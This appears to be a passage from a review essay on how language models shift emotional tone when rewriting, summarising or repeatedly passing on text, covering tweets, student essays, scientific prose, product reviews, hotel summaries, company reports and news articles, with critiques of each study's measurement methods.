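Both rewrites raise positive and negative words by 37.5% each across the two texts combined. Those figures fall within the ranges that Abdulhai and colleagues found in the essays, so their results are as compatible with amplification as with the neutralisation in the Warwick experiment. To tell which happened, a researcher would have to compute each essay's net score before and after revision and check whether the spread narrowed.

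The published examples suggest another explanation, which is that the revisions made the essays more approving. Abdulhai and colleagues describe the revised essays as converging on support for self-driving cars, and positive words increased more than negative ones. A shift towards approval would make the essays more positive overall, and could also narrow the spread if the critical essays changed the most.

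The choice of measuring tool also makes the findings harder to interpret. If a model replaces one very strong word with two mild ones, the NRC count goes up, while VADER, which weighs each word's strength, may give a milder score. Capitals and exclamation marks are common in tweets and rare in student essays, so a model that writes in standard English can remove much more of this kind of intensity from a tweet than from an essay.

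### Scientific prose

Scientific papers show little overt emotion, so a model that polishes them has almost nothing to tone down. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) took 3,000 passages from 2022 computational linguistics papers, mostly from the introductions. They asked colleagues and students for the prompts they used to polish their own writing, settled on ten, and had GPT-3.5 improve each passage with one of them.

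The emotional vocabulary did not change in a consistent direction. Words associated with anger were more typical of the polished passages. Trust words were more typical of papers from before ChatGPT than of later ones, but the polished passages did not confirm that difference. In the student essays, by contrast, trust words clearly became more common. Anger words in a technical paper need not express anger, since "attack", for instance, may refer to a way of testing a computer system.

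Miletić and Falk then asked 20 researchers in the field to compare originals with polished versions. Each researcher judged 20 pairs, and two people judged each of the 200 pairs. On a scale where 0 meant no preference and 2 the strongest preference for the model's version, the averages were:

| Quality | Average preference for the model's version |
|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.44 |
| Excitement | 0.25 |
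| Authenticity | 0.12 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.08 |

The raters found the polished passages clearer and somewhat more exciting. They also rated them slightly more authentic, but the difference in trustworthiness was small enough to be due to chance. On those two qualities, some raters clearly favoured the human originals, while others strongly favoured the model's versions. The five raters interviewed afterwards were generally negative about machine-assisted writing, although the ratings as a whole were favourable.

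These preferences may be stronger than they would be for ordinary polishing, because Miletić and Falk chose the pairs from the 300 in which the two versions differed most and left out passages with obvious machine errors. Even so, the result shows that polishing doesn't always make a text feel flatter. *CLEAR* similarly reports that two reviewers who didn't know which version was which preferred the improved argument 79% of the time.

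Models may pull any text towards a habitual level of emotion, lower than that of an angry tweet and higher than that of a dry introduction, which would explain most of these findings. *DSIPA* (2026) provides some support. Its method for detecting machine-written text has a language model rewrite a text in a neutral tone, then compares the sentiment before and after. Human texts, especially emotional ones, tend to change substantially, while machine-written texts change less.

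Machine-written texts may change less because they are already close to the level at which the rewrite ends up, or because a model can easily reproduce its own kind of phrasing. To test this directly, researchers would need to give tweets, essays and scientific passages to the same model with the same instruction, and score them all in the same way. The experiments so far have used different models, instructions and scoring methods, so nobody can yet say how much of the contrast comes from the texts themselves.

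### Careful instructions and newer models

Tweets still became more neutral when Wang and colleagues told the model to preserve the sentiment and when, in another version, they asked it to correct the grammar. Maddox writes that the instruction to preserve sentiment did not eliminate the tendency, so it may have reduced it.

A request to correct grammar may fail to preserve a text's emotional tone because correct English uses fewer capitals and exclamation marks than angry tweets do. But models also make changes that fixing errors gives them little reason to make. When Abdulhai and colleagues asked for only the necessary corrections to essays, the models still raised the share of adjectives by 40–87% and cut pronouns by 31–56%.

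The emotional vocabulary shifted even more when the researchers left out the expert comments. Someone who tells a model exactly what is wrong with a draft may therefore get back a text closer to the original than someone who just asks for improvements. Requests to expand or complete an essay changed its meaning most.

How much a revision changed the draft also depended on the model. Abdulhai and colleagues measured the change in word frequencies between each draft and its revision, on a scale where 0 means no change. The students' own revisions clustered between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku changed the wording least of the three models but still averaged 0.476, and many of GPT-5 mini's revisions exceeded 0.7. Claude Haiku also changed the emotional vocabulary less than the other models when it had the expert comments.

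Some of this evidence comes from older models. IT Brief UK's *Warwick study reveals sentiment shifts in text rewritten by AI* reported on the early version of the Warwick paper in October 2023, so the original result comes from a model from 2023 or earlier. Wang and colleagues later found the same pattern with a more advanced model. Miletić and Falk chose GPT-3.5 because it was the model most researchers had available when the papers they studied came out.

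The essay results are more recent, since GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash date from 2025, but both models are smaller and cheaper than their makers' best models of that year. None of these experiments used a leading 2026 model, and newer models may well follow an instruction to preserve tone more closely. The 2025 models still replaced writers' vocabulary, as the first generation of chatbots did.

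### When people hand over the writing

People sometimes use a model before they have a finished text. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, randomly assigning 45 to write alone and allowing the other 55 to use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Twelve of the 55 refused to let it write any of their essay. The researchers classed 28 people, including those 12, as light users because they reported generating less than 40% of their text with the model. The other 27 were classed as heavy users. The researchers checked these reports against the recorded conversations.

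GPT-4o then classified each essay as for the claim, against it or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people who wrote alone. This increase is relative, so if 30% of people writing alone had stayed neutral, about 51% of heavy users would have.

Access to the chatbot was assigned at random, but participants chose how much to use it. Someone with no firm opinion about money and happiness might be more inclined to let the chatbot write the essay, and would probably have written a neutral one without it. The difference between heavy users' essays and those of people who wrote alone therefore reflects both the model's effect and differences between the people.

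Comparing all 55 people who had access with all 45 who did not would avoid this problem. If the model had no effect and undecided people were just more likely to use it heavily, the share of neutral essays would be about the same in both groups. If the model caused the whole increase among heavy users and did not affect light users, the share would be about 34% higher in the group with access. Light users' essays resembled the control group's in overall content, which is slight evidence that self-selection does not explain the whole increase.

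An essay can also take a neutral position without having a neutral tone. It could use plenty of emotional words to argue that money brings joy to some people and misery to others, and never say which is more common.

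## Rewriting the same text many times

A text can pass through several language models before anyone reads it. For example, someone uses a chatbot to polish a post about a late delivery, a shopping site's software summarises the post, and another chatbot quotes the summary to a person who asks about the shop. Each later model sees only the previous model's output, so small changes of tone can add up.

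### A simple model of repeated rewriting

Suppose that one rewrite turns a text with sentiment score $s$ into a text with score

$$s' = a + b\,s$$

The number $b$ is the share of the old score that survives, and $a$ is a constant push up or down. If $b$ lies between 0 and 1, differences between texts shrink with every pass, which is neutralisation. The scores approach a resting point, where a further rewrite changes nothing. Setting $s' = s$ gives the resting point $s^* = a/(1-b)$, and after $n$ passes a text that started at $s_0$ has the score

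$$s_n = s^* + b^n (s_0 - s^*)$$

With $a = 0.06$ and $b = 0.7$, the resting point is 0.06/0.3, or +0.20, and each pass removes 30% of the remaining distance to it. A harsh complaint and a warm thank-you note would move like this:

| Passes | Complaint | Thank-you note | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.80 | +0.80 | 1.60 |
| 1 | −0.50 | +0.62 | 1.12 |
| 2 | −0.29 | +0.49 | 0.78 |
| 3 | −0.14 | +0.41 | 0.55 |
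| 5 | +0.03 | +0.30 | 0.27 |
| 10 | +0.17 | +0.22 | 0.05 |

After three passes the complaint is close to neutral, and after five it is faintly positive. The same process would therefore look like neutralisation to a researcher who checked after three passes, and like a change from negative to positive to one who checked after five. If $b$ is above 1, the gap grows with every pass, and the chain amplifies tone until the scores reach the ends of the scale.

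When the passes differ, their order matters. Suppose a summariser halves every score, while a chatbot multiplies it by 0.8 and then adds 0.20. A text that starts at −0.80 ends at −0.12 if the summariser goes first and at −0.22 if the chatbot goes first. The results differ because later passes shrink whatever an earlier pass added, so only the last pass's addition keeps its full size.

The model makes strong assumptions. It keeps $a$ and $b$ fixed for the whole chain and the same for praise and criticism, ignores everything about a text except its score, and leaves out chance. A real chain could have several resting points, such as one for obituaries and another for product reviews. It could also stop early, because there is less to change in a text that a language model has already rewritten, or it could cycle without settling. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), a study of programs that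 language models rewrite repeatedly, treats repeated generation as a process that may contract or cycle periodically.

### Fifty passes with the same instruction

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) repeatedly fed a model's output back to it as the next input. They tested six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, two sizes of Llama 3 and two models from Mistral. They started from 20 human texts (ten news articles, five scientific abstracts and five social media comments) and ran each through 50 passes, five times for every model and instruction. The three instructions were to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to write a new text inspired by it, and to continue it.

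One of the comments was a furious message to a former friend, whom the writer called an "ignorant, arrogant, hypocritical blow-hard". After 50 rephrasings by GPT-3.5, the message still ended the friendship, but it read like a calm letter. The "inspiration" chain ended in a sermon on authentic relationships, and the "continue" chain ended in a loving farewell to a dead friend. Continuations can drift this far because each model passes on only the text it adds, so the original insult is no longer in the input after the first pass.

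Toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language, fell quickly to almost zero. The researchers scored positivity with VADER, which uses a scale from −1 to +1. Under the rephrasing instruction, the spread of positivity scores stayed close to that of the human texts. The two freer instructions changed the spread more, and the scores at which their texts were estimated to settle were between 0.1 and 0.5 higher than for rephrasing.

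To measure the pull, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line as in the model above, but from the original score to the score after all 50 passes, and defined the pull's strength as 1 minus the slope. A strength of 0 means the differences between the original texts remain in full, and 1 means they disappear. "Continue" had the strongest pull, followed by "take inspiration" and then "rephrase". Across the models and the four properties measured (toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length), the pull was 0.22 to 0.42 stronger for "continue" than for "rephrase".

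These instructions differ in other ways besides how much freedom they allow, so the researchers also told Llama 3 8B to make changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical". More freedom again meant a stronger pull on every property except length. A higher temperature strengthened the pull for rephrasing and inspiration but not for continuation. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), which mostly tested repeated translation, likewise found that temperature control and restrictive prompts limited the drift from the original.

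The rephrasing result doesn't fit the table above. With $b = 0.7$, fifty passes would shrink any difference between two texts' scores to less than a ten-millionth of its size. Since the spread survived, either each pass must have kept nearly all of the score, or the models must have changed the tone in the first few passes and then stopped. VADER may also have missed some softening, because it registers little change in long, emotional texts.

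The resting point also depended on the model. Llama 3 8B settled at a lower positivity than four of the other five models. For both Llama models, the final scores formed two clusters, which a single resting point can't produce. When Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B took turns, the chain often settled between their separate resting points. The first pass didn't reliably predict later results. In the inspiration task, Mistral 7B's texts were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after one pass, but after nine passes Llama 3 8B's were much less toxic.

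### Negative details in repeated summaries

An earlier experiment seems to contradict the rise in positivity. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, took stories that psychologists had used in chains of human participants. They had the January 2023 version of ChatGPT shorten each story, then shorten its own summary twice. They ran five chains per experiment and counted which details survived.

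In one story, a girl flies to Australia. She sits near a man with "a nasty cold", which is negative, and moves up to business class, which is positive. ChatGPT's summaries kept a larger share of the negative details than of the positive ones, by about 12 percentage points. Where the story was ambiguous, as when a man takes an old woman's bag, the summaries mostly gave the more negative interpretation. In consumer reports on products such as running shoes, the summaries kept warnings of injury far more often than other statements, and ordinary drawbacks slightly more often than neutral facts.

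People had shown the same preferences with the same material. Acerbi and Stubbersfield suggest that the bias comes from the training text, because people have long passed on bad news more readily than good.

Much of the conflict with Perez and colleagues comes from what each team measured. Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted details, while Perez and colleagues scored wording with VADER. A model can keep every negative detail and still remove the anger, as in the neutralised version of the lamp complaint. VADER may well score such a text as milder than its source, even though a count of its details would show that it favours the negative.

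The tasks also differ in how much the model can add. When it shortens a story, it mainly chooses what to drop, and a cold or a theft may matter more to the plot than a better seat. Continuing a story lets it add cheerful material. Perez and colleagues found more positivity in precisely the tasks that let the model add material.

The model's age probably explains less. Perez and colleagues included a later version of GPT-3.5, the series behind the 2023 ChatGPT, and it produced the loving farewell. But nobody has cleanly separated the explanations. To do that, someone would need to run the Australia story through a current model, count the details that survive, and score the tone.

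### A hundred passes with a newer model

*Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) comes closest to such a test. It asked Gemini 3.0 Flash to pass on "the important parts" of a text to the next AI agent, a task close to summarising, and ran 100 chains of 100 passes for each text. Five of the texts were social media posts about leaving a job and moving to Seattle, which shared the same core facts but each expressed a different emotion. A language model rated the sentiment from 1 (very negative) through 4 (neutral) to 7 (very positive) and named the main emotion.

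| Emotion in the original post | Sentiment at the start | Sentiment after 100 passes | Chains that kept the emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 7.00 | 6.81 | 89% |
| Hope | 7.00 | 6.75 | 32% |
| Disgust | 1.01 | 4.09 | 4% |
| Anger | 1.28 | 2.24 | 94% |
| Anxiety | 1.21 | 2.05 | 96% |

The average of the five posts rose from 3.50 to 4.39 and the gap between the extremes narrowed, so this was both a positivity shift and a neutralisation. But the posts did not reach a single resting point, since after 100 passes the joyful one was still very positive and the angry one still clearly negative. Expressed certainty followed the simple model much more closely. Ten texts about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to dogmatic, started 4.81 points apart on a 0–10 scale and ended only 0.60 apart.

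When hope was lost, it usually became joy, which is a small change. Disgust turned into hope in 61% of chains and into anxiety in 33%. Ghafouri and Ferrara argue that basic emotions persist and complex ones don't, but they used one post per emotion, so the wording of the disgusted post could explain its change equally well. The anger and anxiety results support the idea that content and tone change separately, since the emotion remained recognisable while its expression became milder.

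Another five posts described a similar move, each more excited than the last. All of them lost intensity, mostly within the first ten passes. On a seven-point scale, the most excited post fell from 6.75 to 3.65, and the second most excited fell from 5.05 to 1.50, ending below a post that had started out mild. In the simple model, texts never change order like this. The writer in that second post was both "thrilled" and "terrified", and the post's sentiment dropped from clearly positive to slightly negative. The chain of rewrites may have removed the delight and kept the fear. So repeated rewriting doesn't always make a text more positive, even with a model that usually does.

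The largest change came after the hundredth pass, when the researchers asked Gemini to share the text with a human reader instead of another AI agent. The share of anxious posts that still read as anxious fell from 96% to 27%, and more than half read as hopeful. The anxious posts' average sentiment rose to 5.14, from either 2.05 or 2.55 (the paper gives both figures for the hundredth pass). The share of angry posts that still read as angry fell from 94% to 59%, while joy barely changed.

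Ghafouri and Ferrara attribute this to training that rewards helpfulness, which may lead the model to write in an encouraging tone. They used the human-reader instruction only at the end of a chain, so the experiment can't show whether the 100 earlier passes mattered. Applying the instruction once to the original post might have made it just as hopeful.

Conversations between models show a similar shift. *Don't Get Too Excited* (2025) gave models an emotional state to express and let them chat for 20 rounds. Models told to be negative often scored more than two points more positive than instructed on a standard rating scale. A single reply or continuation more often ends up neutral, as Xu and colleagues found with social media posts. These neutral results may reflect an early stage of the same shift, though differences in the models and texts could also explain the contrast.

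### People take on the model's tone

When a chain includes people, their writing may change too. *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* (Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments with 100 people each. Every participant chatted with two versions of a GPT-4 model and knew that both were AI. Another copy of GPT-4 classified each message as positive, negative, neutral or mixed.

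The table gives the difference between the two versions in standard deviations, first for the model's messages and then for the participants'. A plus sign means such messages made up a larger share with the version named first.

| Versions compared | Model: positive | Model: negative | People: positive | People: negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious vs non-anxious | −2.93 | +1.58 | −0.29 | +0.50 |
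| Extroverted vs introverted | +1.61 | −0.36 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Participant's own personality vs its opposite | +1.00 | −0.74 | +0.28 | −0.51 |

In two of the three experiments, people's messages moved in the same direction as the model's, but much less. In the third, the extroverted version of the model was far more positive than the introverted one, but participants did not follow it, so they were not simply copying a cheerful tone. The two versions in that experiment differed least in negative messages, so people may react more to a model's negative tone than to its positive tone.

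The other two results could also have explanations besides copying. A person who answers an anxious chatbot will probably write about worries, and a classifier can mark a sympathetic reply as negative. Participants also preferred the version that shared their personality, which could have made their messages warmer regardless of the chatbot's tone.

The user's tone also influences the chatbot's. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) found that chatbots' replies matched the user's dominant emotion far more often than expected by chance. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), both sides became more positive as conversations went on. The researchers predicted each message's sentiment from both parties' previous messages and found that each party influenced the other. The user's previous sentiment was the main predictor of the chatbot's, but it mattered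 less on more negative topics.

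## Summarising reviews, news and discussions

A summary leaves out most of its source, so its tone can differ from the source's even when every sentence is true. A person or program writing one has to choose which points to keep, which to put first, how to word them, and how much room to give each side.

### One review, before and after

All of these choices matter in an example from Alessa and colleagues, a customer's review of a Samsung tablet. The review has about 220 words, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's summary has 45. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, classified the review as neutral and the summary as negative.

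The reviewer praised the price, homepages, wallpaper, apps, speed, cloud playback, weight and looks, but complained about the built-in storage, extra storage, manual, connection, speakers and battery. By this count, the summary keeps three of the eight good points (two of them merged as "customization options") and four of the six bad ones.

The summary also changes the order. The review alternates between praise and complaints, and in the middle of the complaints the customer writes "I still really enjoy it most of the time". The summary opens with one clause of praise, followed by "but", and the rest covers only faults and the decision to return the tablet. It has 12 words of praise and 33 words of bad news.

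The new wording weakens the praise and some of the criticism. Three uses of "love" became a single "enjoyed", "battery hog" became "battery drain", and the customer's disappointment is no longer mentioned. The connection problems seem worse, because the new wording omits that they happened only "from time to time".

Nothing in the summary is false, and it arguably conveys the customer's verdict better than the judge's label for the original did. The customer was disappointed and was returning the tablet. The judge labelled the review neutral because it had to pick one class, and "neutral" covers both a flat description and a mixture of love and disappointment. A peer reviewer of the study's revised version, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), made the same objection about mixed texts. So a change from neutral to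 negative may only mean that the summary reduced a mixed review to its overall verdict.

### How often the class changes

In the preprint, four models each summarised 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 broadcast interviews from NPR and CNN. The researchers added two newer models, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, during peer review. These are the framing-change rates:

| Model | Amazon reviews | News interviews |
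|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.9% | 22.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.5% | 21.9% |
| Phi-3 mini | 34.5% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.8% | 45.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.5% | 41.9% |

The first four rows average 21.86%, the figure in the preprint. Adding the last two rows raises the average to 26.42%, the figure in the published version (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025). The university's press office gives it as 26.5%.

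The researchers may not have run all six models in the same way, so the results may not mean that newer models distort more. The added models' summaries were closer to their sources than those of the first four, by a numerical measure of similarity. Llama 3.2's rate on reviews rose from 14.9% to about 24% under several prompts meant to reduce bias, so the set-up alone can change the rate considerably.

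It is also unclear how the reviews were chosen. The preprint describes them as a random sample, but Alessa and colleagues told the peer reviewers that they had taken the 1,000 longest, all at least 790 tokens long. A tablet review of 220 words seems too short to meet that minimum. Very long reviews are probably more mixed than ordinary ones, and a mixed review changes class more easily.

The preprint also breaks the changes down by direction. The ranges below cover its four models, as shares of all summaries:

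| Change of class | Amazon reviews | News interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Positive to neutral | 6.2–21.2% | 1.9–2.4% |
| Negative to neutral | 2.8–6.9% | 8.9–13.1% |
| Neutral to positive | 1.6–2.6% | 2.0–2.9% |
| Neutral to negative | 0.5–0.8% | 7.3–8.6% |
| Negative to positive | 1.4–2.2% | 0.1–0.7% |
| Positive to negative | 0.2–1.8% | 0.0–0.1% |

In reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. The rate was 21.2% for Phi-3 and between 6.2% and 7.4% for the other three models. This does not fit well with UC San Diego's press account, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, which describes the bias in the summaries as "a positive framing". Only about 4% of the review summaries were positive when the review was not. Across all changes, Phi-3 made the sentiment more negative more than twice as often as it made it more positive, while the other three models did each about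 equally often. The press account probably generalises from the study's buying experiment, for which the researchers deliberately picked summaries that had turned positive.

Models could still favour the positive in one sense. If 70% of the reviews were positive and 15% negative, GPT-3.5 Turbo would have moved 11% of the positive reviews to a lower sentiment class and 35% of the negative ones to a higher class. For a shop with mostly happy customers, more summaries would tone down praise than tone down complaints, but any single complaint would be more likely to be toned down than any single positive review.

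For interviews, nearly as many summaries went from neutral to negative as from negative to neutral. A judge that made random errors between those two classes would produce much the same pattern, so only the difference between the two rates is good evidence of a shift. That shift is towards neutral, by 1 to 6 percentage points depending on the model. For reviews, the imbalance between positive and neutral is clearer, at 4 points or more for every model.

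Beyond the scoring, one peer reviewer pointed out that summarising consists of choosing what to emphasise, and that the study had no human summaries to compare with. Alessa and colleagues replied that people could never summarise at this scale, so the useful question is whether the models' changes are acceptable. They also argued that all parts of an interview are equally valid. The senior reviewer answered that if this were true, there would be no point in summarising one. That seems right for interviews, where a summary has to leave out the small talk, but the case for keeping the original balance of praise and criticism is much stronger for a single customer's review.

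### Turning many reviews into one paragraph

A shop that condenses hundreds of reviews has to decide how common a complaint must be before the summary mentions it. *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews* (Zhai and Ching, 2026) describes how Amazon does this. One program extracts the keywords that reviewers mention most often, and another classifies each mention as positive or negative. A small language model then writes a paragraph from the keywords and their overall sentiment. Reviews that mention none of the chosen keywords do not affect the summary. *End-to-End Aspect-Guided Review Summarization at Scale* (Boytsov, DeGenova and colleagues) describes a similar system that likewise keeps each product's most frequent topics.

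Selecting points by frequency favours whatever many people say in similar terms. If 3 of 200 buyers report that a lamp's cable overheats, the cable may never become a keyword, and the summary will then be more positive than a careful reader of all 200 reviews would be. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Lei and colleagues that summaries of opinions can amplify the majority's sentiment and weaken the minority's.

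Summaries can also make reviews sound more negative than they are. *Amazon sellers say misleading AI product reviews threaten sales* (December 2023), a Bloomberg story carried by The Star, reported that some of Amazon's summaries exaggerated negative feedback, while others didn't highlight it. In one example, repeated by PYMNTS, the summary for a board game rated 4.7 stars mentioned "mixed opinions on ease of use", although only 1% of reviews criticised the game on that point.

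That 1% is a share of all reviews, so if only 3% of reviewers mentioned ease of use, a third of them were critical, and "mixed" is a fair description of what they wrote. The summary is misleading because it mentions the topic in just three sentences, so readers will think it is a common concern. Amazon told Bloomberg it had heard "very few concerns" about the feature, according to Modern Distribution Management's *Amazon's AI is Writing Misleading Product Reviews*. Bloomberg looked at dozens of summaries, which is enough to show that the problem existed but not how common it was.

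### Fake reviews count for more

Zhai and Ching argue that selecting content by frequency gives fake reviews extra weight. People paid to praise a product they don't care about tend to mention the same general merits. In an archive of Amazon reviews, those they classed as fake were longer than the others (61 words against 45), more positive and more similar to each other. When they grouped the reviews by theme, 50% of the fake ones fell into a common theme, compared with 42% of the authentic ones.

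That difference alone has a modest effect. If 20% of a product's reviews were fake, they would make up about 23% of the reviews that counted. Zhai and Ching found a wider gap in Amazon's own keywords. For products with suspicious reviews, the number of keyword mentions was 74% of the number of reviews, compared with 40% for other products.

Part of this second gap may be circular, because the suspicious products were those with poor grades from RateBud, a website that considers review text and may well mark down products whose reviews sound alike. Zhai and Ching avoid this problem in their other comparison, between products sold by Amazon itself, which rarely buys reviews, and other sellers' products on the same page of search results. After they allowed for star ratings, the summaries for products sold by Amazon were about 0.07 stars less positive.

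That difference disappeared among products costing more than $100. This would be expected if fake reviews caused the difference, because sellers usually refund the price to people who write fake reviews, which makes faking expensive for expensive products. The refunds also weaken Amazon's assurance, reported by Fortune (2023), that the summaries draw only on trusted reviews from verified purchases, because a paid reviewer who bought the product is still a verified purchaser.

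A shift of 0.07 stars is small. It also differs in kind from the other distortions, because the paragraph the language model writes may fully and accurately reflect the keywords it receives.

### Hotel summaries on TripAdvisor

The strongest claim that summaries are more positive than their sources comes from *Soft Deception by Design* (Quan and Shen, 2026), a presentation on 905 hotels in 21 US cities. Quan and Shen used VADER to score TripAdvisor's AI summaries and 96,630 customer reviews. The summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71. The gap was largest for poorly rated hotels, where it reached about 0.45, and for hotels with few reviews.

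VADER gives longer texts more extreme scores, and the effect could be large here. A text that scores 0.71 would score 0.94 if it were 2.7 times as long and just as warm. But whether the summaries were longer than the typical review matters less than it seems, because Quan and Shen compared one score for each summary with an average of many separate scores. Each furious review lowers that average a lot, whereas the same complaint in a summary is one sentence among several, and VADER adds up the scores of all the words before scaling the total to between −1 and 1.

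Suppose every happy review scores 0.95 and every unhappy one −0.80. A seven-sentence summary has the same proportion of praise to criticism as the reviews, and the word scores add up to +3 in each sentence of praise and −3 in each sentence of criticism.

| Happy reviews | Average review | Faithful summary | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 7 | 0.95 | 0.98 | +0.03 |
| 6 of 7 | 0.70 | 0.97 | +0.27 |
| 5 of 7 | 0.45 | 0.92 | +0.47 |
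| 4 of 7 | 0.20 | 0.61 | +0.41 |
| 3 of 7 | −0.05 | −0.61 | −0.56 |

The second row comes close to the TripAdvisor averages, even though its summary is perfectly balanced. If the sentences were half as emotional, or if there were half as many, the gap would still be 0.19. So the scoring method could produce most or all of the gap that Quan and Shen found.

It could also produce much of the pattern across hotels. In the table, the gap is close to zero for hotels that everyone likes and grows as the reviews become more mixed. Quan and Shen found a similar curve, with a gap near zero at 5 stars and a peak at about 2.5 to 3 stars. They also found that the summaries' scores varied less than the reviews', as happens when most summaries are near the top of VADER's scale.

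Two results are harder to attribute to the scoring. When most reviews are unhappy, a faithful summary should score lower than the average review, as in the last row, so a positive gap at 2.5 stars would suggest a real positivity shift. But the average hotel in the sample had 4.3 stars, and the curve is probably based on few hotels with ratings as low as 2.5. The scoring also doesn't explain why the gap is larger for hotels with few reviews. Quan and Shen suggest that a model given little information defaults to its usual positive phrasing. Scoring both the summaries and the reviews sentence by sentence would do much to settle whether the shift is real.

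### Company reports and missing caveats

Summaries of company reports can amplify tone. *A Scoping Review of ChatGPT Research in Accounting and Finance* (2024) describes a study in which Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev had GPT-3.5 Turbo summarise annual reports and conference calls. They reported that the summaries were richer in information than the originals, and that positive documents became more positive in summary and negative ones more negative.

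Cutting boilerplate could have this effect without changing the balance of good and bad news. For example, a 10,000-word report might contain 200 positive words and 100 negative ones, and its 1,000-word summary 60 and 30. Positive words outnumber negative ones two to one in both, but the surplus of positive words rises from 1% of the text to 3%. In a mostly negative report, the surplus of negative words would grow in the same way.

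Summaries also lose caveats. Lee and colleagues tested this on 300 management discussions from the quarterly filings of large US companies and on 297 earnings calls. They divided the filings into single facts and labelled each one as a headline result, context (such as a caveat or a comparison) or boilerplate. Context made up 25% of the facts in the filings and 9% of those in the summaries. The loss was smaller for earnings calls, which are shorter.

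Leaving out a caveat can make a summary more positive or more negative than the original. "Profit rose 12%, mainly because we sold a building" becomes more positive without its second half, and "Profit fell 12%, mainly because we opened a factory" becomes more negative. Omitting caveats would amplify the original tone when most of them soften the main statement.

To find out whether the losses mattered, Lee and colleagues had two language models read each text and judge whether it was good, neutral or bad news for an investor. The judgement changed for 31.5% of the filings when the models read a summary by GPT-5.4 mini instead of the original. It changed for 7.0% when they reread the original, so most of the changes with summaries were not random. Restoring the missing context reversed 37% of the changed judgements, while restoring the same number of other facts reversed 16–19%.

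Some models' summaries tilted the judges towards good news, and others tilted them towards bad news. Missing context explains part of the change, but no single correction would work for every model's summaries.

### Anger and political stance in the news

News summaries mostly become calmer. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, collected 13,777 articles from 15 US news outlets and had the AI features of three web browsers (Chrome, Edge and Comet) summarise each one. They then compared every summary with its article:

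| | Articles with the feature: summary has less of it | Articles without it: summary adds it |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| Negative wording | 34.8% | 8.8% |
| Fear | 21.2% | 11.7% |

Anger may fade more than fear because it depends more on wording. A summary can drop an angry quotation and still report the dispute, but a summary of a hurricane warning has to mention the hurricane. The same reasoning could explain why summaries strengthen the tone of company reports but weaken that of news. The easiest parts to cut from a company report are neutral, while those in a news article include the quotations and anecdotes that carry much of the feeling.

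Political slant also weakened. About 31% of the slanted articles got less slanted summaries, and about 95% of the neutral articles got neutral ones. Roughly 1,650 summaries weakened an article's slant, while 440 added slant to a neutral article. Random labelling errors would produce similar numbers of each, so most of the weakening is probably real, although a short summary also gives the labelling program less text to judge.

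The effect differed by party. Summaries toned down 41.2% of the articles favourable to Republicans but only 22.6% of those hostile to them. For Democrats the figures were almost equal, at 34.9% and 33.3%. Xia and colleagues suggest that the articles themselves may explain this, because journalists express support and hostility in different ways. If they convey hostility by reporting events, such as a court case, and support through adjectives, a summary will keep more of the hostility.

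Edge's summaries changed the tone most. They reduced anger in 73% of the angry articles, compared with 53% for Chrome and 42% for Comet. They also weakened the slant of 53% of right-leaning articles but only 34% of left-leaning ones. Yet Edge was the most accurate of the three, and the articles supported 88.3% of the sentences in its summaries, compared with 76.6% for Chrome. Checking the summaries only for factual errors would not have revealed the change in tone.

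Older systems also altered political stance. *P^3SUM* (2023) tested six summarisers, including GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT, with a program that sorts texts into left, centre and right, and found that they changed the stance of news articles significantly. By the same measure, so did more than half of the reference summaries in two standard collections, which developers train their systems to imitate.

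## Writing from a prompt and suggesting words

If the customer with the cracked lamp had written no letter and only told a chatbot to write to the shop about a lamp that arrived broken, the draft would probably have been calmer than the customer's own letter. But that instruction doesn't include the three-week wait or the two unanswered messages, so a person given the same instruction would also have had little to be angry about.

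### Setting a person and a model the same task

A problem with most comparisons between models' drafts and human writing is that the models have less information than the human writers had. Muñoz-Ortiz, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2024), in *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text*, gave six models the headlines of 13,371 New York Times articles, each followed by the first three words of the article's opening paragraph, and had the models continue the text. The journalists knew the full story when they wrote those paragraphs. A model given only the headline and three words has to repeat the headline or invent details, and the researchers acknowledge that a person would have to do the same.

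A summary of the article gives the model more information, but whoever writes the summary decides how much of the tone to include. For *A linguistic comparison between human- and AI-generated content*, Rodrigues, Sturm and Pinheiro (2026) reduced Portuguese news articles to prompts of about a sentence. One prompt for a false story was a request for instructions for an old recipe promoted as a natural cure for cancer. Any anger at doctors in the original article would be missing from that prompt.

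Longer prompts carry more of the original text's tone. Mansfield, Laudenbach and Brown (2026), in *Beyond the “Feeling” of AI*, gave 12 models about 500 words of a human text, asked for the next 500, and compared these with what the person had written next. This is probably the fairest design for prose, but a model may treat its 500 words as a complete assignment and finish with an upbeat conclusion, while the human text is still in the middle of its argument.

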